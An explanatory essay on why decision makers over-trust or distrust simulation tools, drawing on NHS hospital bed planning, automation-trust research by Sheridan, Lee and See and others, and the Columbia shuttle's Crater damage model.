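# Over-trust and distrust of simulation tools by decision makers who do not understand the models

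## Simulation tools, trust and reliance

A model is a simplified representation of a system in equations, rules or learned parameters. A simulation runs a model to see how the system would behave under given conditions. Governments and firms use simulations when they cannot experiment on the real system. A hospital planner, for example, cannot build the same hospital in several sizes to compare how quickly each fills up. The modeller builds and runs the model, and often has to explain it too. The decision maker, who acts on the results, is usually someone else, with little training in modelling and no time to read the code.

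Some decision makers over-trust a simulation tool, accepting its results without question when it deserves less trust for the use at hand. Others distrust it, ignoring its results or abandoning it although it deserves more trust. Doubt that fits the evidence is warranted doubt, which is not a failure.

### From a problem to a number of beds

England's New Hospital Programme covers 46 building schemes at a cost of about £60 billion, and the last is due to open in 2045-46, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on the New Hospital Programme* (2026). Planners have to decide how many beds each hospital gets. Chris Beeley is head of data science at the Strategy Unit, the NHS analysis team that built the programme's demand model. He says that a hospital that is too small soon overflows, while one that is too big looks like a waste of public money. The right size, he says, depends on how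 healthy people will be in 2040 and what medicine will be able to do by then.

Hon's *Building a model by the NHS, for the NHS* outlines the team's method, which is to take a hospital's own patient records from an agreed baseline period and adjust them to reflect the changes planners expect. Some of those changes are demographic. Others concern what the team calls potentially mitigable activity, roughly the hospital care that patients could avoid or receive elsewhere. How much of this care will be avoided or moved is a matter of judgement.

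Turning such a model into software forces choices that few people outside the team will hear about. For example, *Using stochastic simulation modelling to study occupancy levels* examines small Norwegian units that spare patients a hospital admission, using a smaller model that updates its list of patients once a day, at midnight. Real patients come and go at all hours, so a bed that one patient leaves in the morning may or may not serve another that evening. The modellers dealt with this by applying a "50–50 rule", which is reasonable, but another team might have chosen differently and got a different occupancy. Admissions data also leave out patients whom a ward could not take for lack of a bed, as *Evaluating the Bias in Hospital Data* points out, so a model that relies on them can understate need on the wards that were short of beds.

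In each run, according to the Strategy Unit's *Case study presentation* (2025), the program draws values for the uncertain parameters from normal distributions (bell curves) and calculates the resulting demand for inpatient, outpatient and emergency care. It does this 256 times and plots the spread of results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. One run might combine rapid ageing with little success in moving care out of hospital, while another might combine slow ageing with more success.

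A building, however, has one size. For users who need a single figure, the guide *Key Outputs of the Model* offers the average of all the runs. Planners still have to convert demand into beds. If patients will need *D* bed-days in a year, and planners want beds to be in use a fraction *u* of the time, then

beds = *D* / (365 × *u*)

A hospital with 182,500 bed-days a year has 500 patients in bed on an average night. It needs 526 beds at 95% occupancy and 543 at 92%. Occupancy is an input that somebody picks, sometimes without much thought. Gooroo's *Planning beds bed occupancy and risk* (2019) opens with an imagined planning conversation in which one person asks what occupancy to assume and the other replies, "Let's use 85 per cent."

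The programme's planners now assume 92% occupancy, down from 95% in the 2023 plans, and hospitals built to the new standard design will have on average 6% more overnight beds. The National Audit Office judges the modelling more rigorous and more transparent than what it replaced, so this is an example of fairly good practice. Even so, a board member who reads "6% more beds" cannot see the baseline records, the coding choices or the spread of the 256 runs behind the figure. The board member also cannot see how much it depends on the NHS treating more patients outside hospital, which the auditors single out as the condition for the whole projection. The spread of the runs reflects only the uncertainties the modellers included, so if the shift away from hospital care falls short by more than they allowed for, the hospitals will be too small however many times the program ran.

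A briefing that reports only the average from a sound model can be accurate and still mislead a decision maker. *A modelling tool for capacity planning in acute and community stroke services* describes a simulated ward in which patients need nine beds on average and daily occupancy follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random arrivals. A decision maker who is told only the average and provides nine beds will have too few on about 41% of days. The same simulation shows that fifteen beds would reduce shortages to about 2% of days, but 40% of those beds would be empty on average.

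### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Definitions of trust usually start from a theory about people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, even if they can't be monitored. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extended the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See credit the American engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust may mediate relationships between people and automation as it does those between people. Sheridan also named attributes of a system on which such trust rests. The two definitions can reasonably be combined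 for simulations, so that trust is a person's willingness to depend on a tool when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them.

Extending the idea of trust from people to tools is open to objection. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, and that meteorologists only supply the odds. By that definition, people can trust the makers of a simulation but not the simulation itself. Lee and See, however, cite evidence that people respond to technology socially and that their trust in a machine, which researchers can measure consistently, influences whether they use it. That seems enough to justify speaking of trust in a tool. But the objection still has some force here, because a hospital board that has never opened the software depends partly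 on the tool and partly on the analysts who vouch for it, and its members may well trust one more than the other.

Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, namely how far it deserves to be relied on for a given use. Mayer and colleagues traced a person's perceived trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See's review gives the counterparts for automation as performance (how reliably it achieves the user's goals), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Mayer and colleagues wrote that anyone who asks "Do you trust them?" must add "trust them to do what?" For example, a national demand model may be a good guide to how an ageing population affects bed-days but a poor guide to how many beds a single ward needs on a bad night in January.

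Reliance is what a person does with the output. It often follows trust, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Similarly, a planning director may think well of the demand model and still reuse last year's bed count because the business case is due on Friday. People can also rely on something they do not trust. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee can cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Likewise, if a funding body accepts only applications with figures from an approved model, a planner who thinks the model worthless will still submit its figures. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that people act on their trust only when it exceeds the risk they perceive. A manager might therefore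 let a simulation set next week's rota but not the size of a building, while trusting it equally in both cases.

The standard terms for failures of reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring it. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they identified false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected the automated controllers.

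Over-trust tends to lead to misuse of a simulation tool, and distrust tends to lead to disuse. Most researchers therefore hope to improve calibration, the match between a person's trust and the tool's trustworthiness. But people's reliance on a tool does not always reflect their trust in it. A planner who submits figures he does not believe may be misusing the model without over-trusting it, and a director who skips a simulation to meet a deadline may trust it completely. Teaching them how the model works would not help either of them. Anyone who sees a decision maker ignore a simulation therefore still needs to find out whether that person distrusts it.

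Trust is harder to calibrate for simulations than for the automation in these studies, because a simulation's errors can take years to appear. A navigation system that fails will put the ship aground within days. The Strategy Unit's model projects demand for about 2041, and by then many of those who relied on it will have left their jobs.

### What it means to check a simulation

Whether trust in a tool is too high or too low depends on how reliable the tool is. Modellers have long assessed this through verification and validation, which bodies such as NASA have built into formal credibility standards. Verification checks whether the software correctly carries out the model its designers intended, so software can pass even if the model is wrong. In the Norwegian program, a verifier would check that the code applies the 50–50 rule as written. Validation checks whether the model represents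 the real system well enough for a stated purpose. Here, a validator would test whether the rule gives occupancies close to those of real units.

Validation establishes only that a model is accurate enough within its "domain of applicability" (Yilmaz and Liu, 2020, *Model credibility revisited*). A model's validated range is the set of conditions under which someone has checked it against reality. Outside that range, the program still runs and prints a number that looks no different from those it prints inside it.

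The 85% figure in the imagined planning conversation shows how easily people can cite a result without the conditions that produced it. Many hospitals aim to stay below 85% occupancy, and Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare has published that target for unplanned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. The usual support for the figure is a 1999 simulation. According to *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers*, it modelled a single pool of 200 medical beds and set the difference between summer and winter admissions artificially low. In such a pool, immediate access to a bed began to fail at 80% to 85% occupancy. A separate calculation using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, closely matches this result.

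Small wards differ because a few extra patients make up a larger share of the total. *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy* (Proudlove, 2024) applies a simple queueing model to a children's unit in Greater Manchester with 34 beds and an average occupancy of 54%. The unit looks wasteful to a manager aiming for 85%. Cutting it to 22 beds would raise occupancy to 85%, but it would also raise the chance that every bed is full from 0.1% to 34%. *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy* (Pratt and Wood, 2021) simulates wards using lengths of stay from patient records across England. It puts the right average occupancy at 45–79% for a 15-bed ward and 64–84% for a 50-bed ward. A manager who applied the 1999 simulation's result to the children's unit would therefore be over-trusting it, even if the simulation were entirely sound.

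### Four things a decision maker may not understand

A decision maker may fail to understand a model in several ways. They may not know its mechanism, which is how it turns inputs into results. They may not know its assumptions, such as the 92% occupancy or the expected shift of care into the community. Someone who knows both may still not know the uncertainty, meaning how far the true figure could lie from the one in the briefing. A decision maker may also not know the tool's track record, which is how well its earlier results matched what then happened.

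People can know about a model's mechanism, assumptions or track record without knowing about the others. The stroke modellers used a visual display of patients moving between wards to explain the logic to clinicians. A clinician who has watched it understands some of the mechanism but has not learned whether the model's past projections came true. A finance director who remembers that the last forecast was badly wrong knows part of the track record and perhaps nothing else. Beeley argues that publishing the demand model's code builds trust and confidence because anyone can now examine and test it. People who read code can now see the mechanism and many of the assumptions, but they cannot learn from the code how accurate the projections for 2041 will be. Greater trust is also an improvement only where people trusted the model too little before.

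Not understanding a model may contribute to both over-trust and distrust, but explaining the model may not correct either. Yilmaz and Liu hold that users who know the subject evaluate a model more rigorously, while those who lack the background are likely to find it credible, though they offer this as part of a theory, not as a test result. Lee and See, however, cite field studies by Shoshana Zuboff in which factory operators who had already worked with computer systems were more trusting, so unfamiliarity may also be associated with rejection. If both observations hold, ignorance alone cannot explain whether a person trusts a tool too much or too little. Something else must also influence them, perhaps a deadline, the reputation of whoever built the tool, or the memory of a failed forecast. Explaining the model might not change that influence. It might also provide the wrong one of the four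 kinds of understanding, for instance by showing the mechanism to someone who needed to know how often the tool had been right.

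## Sheridan's seven attributes of trust, applied to simulations

If ignorance of a model cannot by itself explain why people trust it too much or too little, it would help to know what else they base their trust on. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer whom Lee and See credit with bringing trust into the study of automation, listed seven attributes of trust, two of which concern the person more than the machine. He had in mind operators who work alongside an automated system every day, so his list fits users of simulations less well.

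### Trust in supervisory control

Sheridan earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959, with a thesis on systems that include a human operator, and stayed there for most of his career. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the history of his field from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls. They then modeled the whole loop of communication, decision and control, including the operator, and later turned to computers that help operators make decisions and then carry them out.

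Computers changed the operator's job from steering a process by hand to giving a computer instructions and watching it work. Engineers call this supervisory control because it resembles the work of a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Like a manager, the supervisor of a power station cannot check everything. Sheridan returned to the question of trust in 1983, when he chaired a workshop of nine experts in Florida.

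In the workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), Sheridan and Hennessy argued that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whether or not they are right. Operators who distrust it may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point they will prefer to do the job themselves. A planner who reworks a demand model's projections in a private spreadsheet does much the same. Sheridan and Hennessy expected trust to become more appropriate with time, provided the system gave reasonable feedback. They did not think operators would necessarily trust a system more if they saw more of its workings. They also cited research in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

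Sheridan's seven attributes come from a 1988 paper on trust in military command and control systems. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for Europe's air traffic agency, he claimed that the attributes would let researchers define trust operationally, measure it and model it. Sheridan restated the list in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019) and mentioned his later work on quantitative models of trust. The 2019 paper presents concepts and hypotheses but no new data, so the list is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement about what matters.

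### The seven attributes

The table gives the attributes in Sheridan's order, with a question that a decision maker could ask about a simulation under each.

| Attribute | Meaning for automation | Question about a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | It makes few errors | How close did earlier results come to what then happened? |
| Usefulness | It can do what matters most | Does it answer the question we have to decide? |
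| Robustness | It can cope with variations of the task | Would it still work for a place or a year unlike those the modellers checked? |
| Understandability | The user can see how and why it does what it does | Can someone explain why the result came out this way? |
| Explication of intent | The user can learn from it what it will do next | Is this a forecast, or the result of assuming that a plan succeeds? |
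| Familiarity | The user has past experience of it | Have I seen it proved right, or have I just seen it often? |
| Dependence | The user needs it, compared with other ways of doing the task | How would we decide if we did not have it? |

Sheridan treats familiarity and dependence as attributes of the user's trust, and the other five as properties that make the automation trustworthy. He calls all seven objective, meaning that researchers could in principle measure them. The questions in the table are not his, and some attributes needed more adapting than others to apply to simulations.

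Statistical reliability is easy to define for a machine that repeats the same operation thousands of times, because someone can count the failures. No one can do this for a model that projects hospital demand for 2041. Modellers can instead compare its results with data from past years, but one close match could be luck, so a decision maker should ask how many comparisons they made. Errors are also harder to define for a simulation. If it gives a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time, a single outcome outside the range does not show that the model is wrong. This should happen in one case out of five, so it takes a series of outcomes to show whether the ranges are too narrow.

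A simulation can be reliable without being useful. Even if a tool predicted the average occupancy of the Greater Manchester children's unit perfectly, the unit's manager could not work out from that average alone how often every bed would be full. Usefulness therefore depends on the decision as much as on the software, and a tool that helped one committee may be of little use to another.

The nearest counterpart to robustness is how wide a range of conditions a model has been validated for. A hospital model may match twenty ordinary winters and then fail in a pandemic because patients stop coming in for routine care. Decision makers therefore need to ask about robustness separately from reliability, especially when they want a simulation because they expect the future to differ from the past.

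Understandability covers how a model works and, if the explanation is good, what it assumes, but not how uncertain the result is. Sheridan adds that with the huge neural networks used in deep learning, users essentially cannot understand how the automation reached its decision.

Explication of intent is the hardest attribute to apply to simulations. An autopilot can signal that it is about to turn, but a planning simulation has no upcoming action to signal. Decision makers instead need to know whether a result is a forecast or the consequence of an assumption. When a run assumes that the health service will treat many more patients outside hospital, its bed count shows what would follow if that happened, not whether it will happen. A board that reads the bed count as a forecast is over-trusting it, and a sentence from the modeller could prevent the mistake.

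In Sheridan's view, the most important attribute depends entirely on the context. His examples are a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown, where statistical reliability is critical and almost nothing else matters, and an espresso machine that its owner returns to the shop because the instructions make no sense. The same applies to simulations. A manager who uses one to set next week's rota can soon see how often it is right and may not need to know much about how it works. A board that uses one to decide the size of a building has no such series of results to check, so it has more reason to ask about robustness and to look for someone who can explain the result.

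### How trust can rise while the tool stays the same

Suppose a planning director has used a demand model for three business cases, and the funding body has approved all three. The director now knows the charts and vocabulary and presents the results with ease. But no patient has yet entered any of the new buildings, so nobody knows whether the projections were right. The approvals show only what the funding body will accept. The director has become more familiar with the model, but its reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and explication of intent have not changed. If the director's trust has also grown, nothing about the model justifies the increase.

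Familiarity can also improve people's judgement when they can see the results. Air traffic controllers accept and rely on a warning system called Short-Term Conflict Alert, despite its known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and can see the benefits of using it. But a controller who gets an alert can check on the radar whether there was a conflict, while the planning director had no such check for the three business cases.

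Dependence could also raise trust. If the hospital disbands the small team that used to estimate beds by hand, the model becomes the only source of a figure, and anyone who doubts it has no alternative to offer. Board members may find it more comfortable to believe the model than to admit that they are basing decisions on a number they cannot defend. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The essay lists "misplaced trust" as part of the alienation that automation can cause, together with deskilling and the abandonment of responsibility.

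Counting dependence as an attribute of trust is a problem, however, because dependence is close to reliance, which can exist without trust. A planner may have to submit figures from an approved model, for example, without trusting it. In his 2019 paper, Sheridan accepts the actual use of automation as a measure of trust, which makes trust and reliance still harder to separate. For simulations, it seems safer to treat dependence as a circumstance that may increase trust, and to check separately whether it has.

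### Muir and Moray's six attributes

The psychologist Neville Moray, who attended the 1983 workshop, worked on the same question in Toronto with his doctoral student B. M. Muir. They listed six attributes: reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. Predictability, dependability and faith come from a 1985 psychological model of trust between partners in close relationships.

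Sheridan argues that his list mostly agrees with Muir and Moray's. Both include reliability. He matches their dependability with his usefulness, their competence with his robustness, and their predictability with his understandability, since users who know how a machine works can predict what it will do. He traces faith to familiarity and to knowing the automation's intent, and responsibility to familiarity and dependence. He concedes that others could read Muir and Moray's terms differently.

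Faith should be considered separately for simulations. Kelly and colleagues explain that, in the model of close relationships, predictability and dependability rest on past experience, while faith means going beyond the evidence to situations that have not yet arisen. Anyone who accepts a projection for 2041 has to do this to some degree. Familiarity and a clear statement of intent may encourage people to do so, but neither helps them judge whether it is sensible. Responsibility is also hard to apply, because software cannot answer for a hospital that turns out too small, though the modeller or the organisation behind the model might.

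Muir's experiments put people in charge of a simulated industrial plant and let them choose between automatic and manual control. Participants had to judge the automatic controller, and the simulation only stood in for a factory. According to Kelly and colleagues, Muir found that when operators said they trusted a machine, they mostly meant that they expected it to do its job properly. Muir and Moray also found that distrust could spread within a single component. A faulty display on a pump made people trust that pump's control system less, even though it worked well. The distrust did not spread to separate systems of a similar kind.

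### Railway signallers and understanding

Laboratory studies like Muir's generally find that reliability and competence matter most to trust. Researchers looked for the same pattern in a real workplace by observing British railway signallers who use Automated Route Setting. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which trains go first when some are late. Signallers can let it run or set a route themselves.

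The researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, in four signalling centres. For 90 minutes, they recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds, then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system. The signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, but the figure ranged from 1% to 19%, even though people at the same workstation faced almost identical traffic.

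The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most, to see whether these differences were related to trust. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree with the statement "I trust ARS" and to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Only one of six statements about reliability and competence separated the two groups. The researchers concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems.

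The study cannot show that reliability matters less, because all the signallers used the same system. Its actual reliability can hardly have differed much between them, so it cannot explain why some trusted the system more than others. The comparison also rests on 13 people. With 19 statements and three ways of grouping the signallers, there were 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine looked significant, so chance may explain some of these results but probably not all of them. A single session was also not always a good guide to a signaller's habits. One man, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened at very different rates, although trains ran smoothly both times.

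Nobody tested whether the signallers who said they understood the system actually did. Understanding may have led them to trust it, but people who already trust a system may also feel that they understand it. Their answers suggest that they had learned when to trust it. They agreed that it performs well when trains are running normally, and many strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Few users of a planning simulation will ever be able to draw that distinction from experience.

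### What an operator has that a decision maker lacks

An operator learns quickly whether trust was justified. Moray's later experiments with John Lee, which Kelly and colleagues review, found that people start a task with a certain level of trust, and that after that only their one or two most recent experiences change it. A statistical model based on this idea predicted when operators would take over from the automation, and in some cases it explained more than 80% of the variation. In related experiments, trust dropped abruptly after faults and recovered after a period without them. These findings depend on a steady supply of recent experience, which a hospital board doesn't have when it commissions one simulation for one building.

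Sheridan and Hennessy describe a supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from what happened. A board can plan and instruct the modeller, but the feedback that was supposed to make its trust more appropriate does not arrive in time to help.

Even a late outcome may be a poor test of a simulation. If a simulation projects a shortage of beds and the health service responds by treating more people at home, the shortage may never appear. The projection will then look wrong, even though the shortage might have occurred without that response. A signaller who overrides the system also never sees what it would have done with that train, but he will see what it does with hundreds of others.

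The difference is in how quickly and how often users can compare predictions with outcomes, and many simulations allow quick, frequent comparison. The 1984 report describes a hypothetical supervisor whose computer runs its model in fast time to answer the question "what would happen if". That supervisor is using a simulation and will soon see what the real process does. A bed manager who simulates the coming week can compare the result with the wards 52 times a year. Sheridan's attributes and the laboratory findings should apply fairly well to users like these, but they apply badly to someone who uses a simulation once to make a decision that will last for decades.

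Operators can also take over from the machine. Lee and Moray found that people's reliance on automation depends on their confidence in their own abilities as well as on their trust in the machine. A decision maker who rejects a simulation still has to choose a number of beds, and may use last year's figure or a consultant's estimate, which they may be no better able to check.

The list has no attribute for the modeller, either. Sheridan's operator deals directly with the machine, whereas most decision makers see a simulation only as a few slides that someone else has prepared. They have to judge whether that person is competent and would report an unwelcome result. In his 2019 paper, Sheridan adds six attributes from moral psychology, including fairness and loyalty, which he applies to automation as it becomes more intelligent. For a simulation, it makes more sense to ask about the fairness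 and loyalty of the people who present it. For example, a modeller whose employer will build the hospital may have a reason to prefer a large one.

### What goes with confidence in a simulation

A survey of people who work with simulations gives some support to the idea that the modeller matters. *On the factors influencing confidence in models and simulations for decision-making* (Schwarzburg, Trauer and Rebentisch, 2024) reports 40 responses, mainly from engineers, analysts and managers in industry. The researchers recruited through a network of European car makers and suppliers, research contacts and the alumni of an MIT management programme. Each respondent answered questions about the model, the modeller and their own situation in a recent case where a simulation had contributed to a product decision.

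The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer similarly. This produced nine groups, which they call predictors of confidence. Five describe the model (capability, history, validity, reliability and accessibility), two describe the modeller (integrity and competence), and two describe the person using the results (trusting nature and risk awareness).

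The word "predictor" overstates the evidence for some of the nine factors. Factor analysis shows which answers go together, but not whether they go with confidence. When Schwarzburg and colleagues checked that separately, overall confidence was mainly related to four factors: validity, integrity, trusting nature and risk awareness. The link with trusting nature is less informative than it sounds. The researchers left out people's general tendency to trust because it was hard to measure. Their "trusting nature" factor instead combined how trustworthy respondents found the model and the modeller with how comfortable they were using the results for a business case. People who found a simulation trustworthy would be expected to have confidence in it.

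The modeller's integrity, which covered cooperation, communication, professional standards and openness about a model's strengths and limits, was related to overall confidence. The modeller's competence, which covered expertise in the subject and skill at the task, was among the predictors with the weakest correlations. When respondents ranked eight things that might inspire confidence, engineers and executives put trust in the modeller at or near the top. Modellers put it last and gave priority to verification and validation, credible results and explanations. A modeller who plans a briefing around what would convince another modeller may therefore misjudge an audience of engineers or executives.

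Confidence and reliance were positively correlated (r = 0.52), so differences in confidence accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in how much people relied on a simulation (0.52² ≈ 0.27). Deadlines, rules and habit may explain some of the rest. Reliance was lowest among people with less than two years' experience of the type of simulation and highest among those with 13 years or more. Familiarity may raise trust, but it's also possible that experienced people had learned which simulations to choose, or that those who found simulations useless had moved to other work.

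With only 40 volunteers, these results are suggestive at best, and Schwarzburg and colleagues say that a larger and more systematic sample is needed to generalise from them. Many of the respondents were also engineers and modellers who knew how simulations work. The researchers call for work on decision makers who depend on simulations they do not use directly, and these are the people who most need help judging the results.

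A larger sample would still not show whether the confidence was justified, because the survey recorded how sure people felt and how much they relied on the results but did not compare those results with how the products later performed. Schwarzburg and colleagues suggest that practitioners emphasise the predictors when they present a simulation to decision makers. That is sound advice when a model is good but nobody believes the modeller. However, a cooperative modeller who communicates well could also follow it with a bad model, which would probably make decision makers more confident in a result they should doubt.

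## How to recognise over-trust and where it comes from

In a meeting, someone who over-trusts a bad simulation can look just like someone who rightly trusts a good one, because both quote the result confidently and ask few questions about it. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out what the result can support and then watch how the person uses it. Over-trust has several visible signs, most of which arise because the person doesn't know something about the model.

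### Leaving the validated range

Users have to know where a simulation's validated range ends. If nobody has told them, they will probably judge the tool by how well it has done so far.

A theory of how people learn to rely on machines may explain why they carry trust from past successes over to cases where they shouldn't. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) treats the calibration of trust as ordinary learning from memory. In its computer model of a user, each experience with a tool leaves a record of the situation, the person's choice and the outcome. In a new situation, the person recalls similar experiences and expects a blend of their outcomes, with frequent and recent experiences counting more. Each time a memory comes up, it gains strength in proportion to *t*^(−*d*), where *t* is the time since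 that occasion and *d* is the rate of forgetting. If *d* is 0.5, an occasion 100 days ago adds a tenth as much as one yesterday.

Lebiere and colleagues tested the theory on a search task in which an automated assistant correctly pointed to the target 70% of the time. The computer model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to the human participants' ratings.

If people judge simulations in the same way, a manager who remembers a bed model always succeeding will expect it to succeed again, even in a pandemic. The experiment did not test this, but it would explain how accurate experience can lead to over-trust.

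The sign to look for is people applying a model's results to a place, year or size of system for which nobody has checked the model against reality. An observer can ask a user for the most extreme case in which the model was checked. A user who cannot answer, and had not thought to ask, is relying on the model without knowing whether they are using it outside the range in which it was checked.

### A precise number from five runs

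Suppose an analyst simulates a clinic five times and gets mean waits of 24, 41, 29, 36 and 28 minutes. In the briefing, the analyst gives the clinic's director only the average, 31.6 minutes. The decimal place suggests more precision than five runs can provide.

The spread of the runs shows how uncertain the average is. Their standard deviation is 6.8 minutes. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of the average, about 3.0 minutes. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side:

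31.6 ± 2.78 × 3.0, or about 23 to 40 minutes

If the clinic has promised patients an average wait below 35 minutes, the interval shows that the simulation results are inconclusive, and two of the five runs were over the limit. Without that information, "31.6" looks like a pass.

Even a director who sees the interval may misread it as the range for a single run. It estimates the average that the model would reach after a very large number of runs, and the 41-minute run falls outside it. If the runs follow a bell curve, a 95% range for a sixth run would be much wider, about 11 to 52 minutes.

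The analyst could narrow the interval with more runs. About 180 would bring the margin down to one minute, and about 71,000 would justify the decimal place. But any errors in the model would affect every run. Rerunning a simulation to see whether it is right is much like hitting a calculator button twice to make sure of an answer, a habit that a biologist quoted in Turkle's *Simulation and Its Discontents* complains about.

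A small error in the inputs can change the result more than all the variation between runs. In the simplest queueing model, which has one clinician and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of time the clinician is busy. Suppose the analyst's model has the clinician busy 85% of the time, but the clinic's records omit patients who gave up and left, so true demand is 5% higher. The clinician would then be busy 89% of the time, and the average wait would rise from 31.6 to about 46 minutes, well outside the interval of 23 to 40.

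The interval is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Models as Economic Guides* likewise argues that the usual methods for models that weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy give "optimistic lower bounds on the true uncertainty". Oreskes goes further in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, arguing that no model can fully specify a complex natural system, so its predictions always carry uncertainties that nobody can fully specify. A clinic is simpler than the climate, but a model of it also leaves things out, and no formula will show how much they matter.

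A decision maker who treats a single number as certain will often use it to make distinctions it cannot support. For example, the director might choose one appointment system over another because their simulated waits are 31.6 and 33 minutes, or report a breach when the real wait is 34.

### Realistic graphics

Many simulation packages can animate a run, showing people queueing at a desk or lying in beds. Some of what viewers see may come from the graphics rather than the model. The Norwegian bed model updates its list of patients only at midnight, so anyone who animated a patient leaving after breakfast would have to invent the time, and viewers could not tell this detail from those the model calculated.

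Animation can help people find errors in a model. A nurse who watches simulated patients go to the wrong ward has found an error that she might never have found in the code. But an animation shows only how the model works, so if it also makes her trust the forecast more, what she saw doesn't justify that extra trust.

Making a model more realistic can also mislead. Oreskes says that trying to capture all the complexity of a natural system leads to a paradox. Each added process brings more parameters to estimate, so a model can become more like the real system but harder to test.

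Measuring how much realistic graphics raise trust requires an experiment. Researchers could give similar groups of managers the same results with plain or realistic graphics, using an accurate model for some groups and a poor one for others. If realism raised confidence in the poor model as much as in the accurate one, it would be causing over-trust. A preference for the animated version would not be enough evidence, since viewers may just find it easier to follow. Until an experiment shows this effect, the danger is plausible but unproven, and perhaps more plausible where a language model lets the simulated people talk.

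People show over-trust when they cite the simulation's display as evidence that the model is right. For example, a board member may say that the model must be right because "you can see the ward filling up", but the display only shows what follows from the model's assumptions.

### Accepting the computer's answer over other evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Lebiere and colleagues describe operators who overestimate a tool and begin to follow its recommendations instead of staying vigilant and analysing carefully themselves. This causes harm when the tool is wrong and the operator accepts its recommendation without scrutiny. Lebiere and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can damage performance more than complacency does.

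Suppose a simulation shows that a ward has spare beds on Mondays, but the ward's senior nurse reports patients waiting on trolleys every Monday morning. A manager shows automation bias by dismissing her report without checking the Monday records, which would take a few minutes and could show whether she is right. Siding with the simulation is not necessarily biased in itself, because the nurse may be remembering a few bad weeks.

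Choosing a less accurate tool is over-trust only if the person doesn't know how much accuracy they are giving up. In the search task that Lebiere and colleagues used, participants could take an instant cue from the automated assistant or wait five seconds for a human commander whose cues were always correct. Someone in a hurry might reasonably take the faster cue while knowing that it would be wrong 30% of the time. Similarly, a manager may use a rough simulation because a better study would take six months.

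An observer can ask what the manager looked at besides the simulation's output, and watch how the manager reacts when evidence conflicts with it. People who over-trust a simulation tend to look for faults in the evidence but not in the model.

### Columbia and the Crater program

On 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage, partly with a program called Crater. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the engineers' analysis and how managers used it.

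Crater predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside from heat. It comes from an equation that engineers developed in 1966 to assess damage from tiny meteoroids, and that others later adapted to the tiles:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*ₚ^0.27 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*ₜ^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of penetration, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*ₚ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*ₜ are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, so only its tests supported the equation.

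Those tests used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. The team's larger estimate of the foam block was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated the block at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the volume of that projectile.

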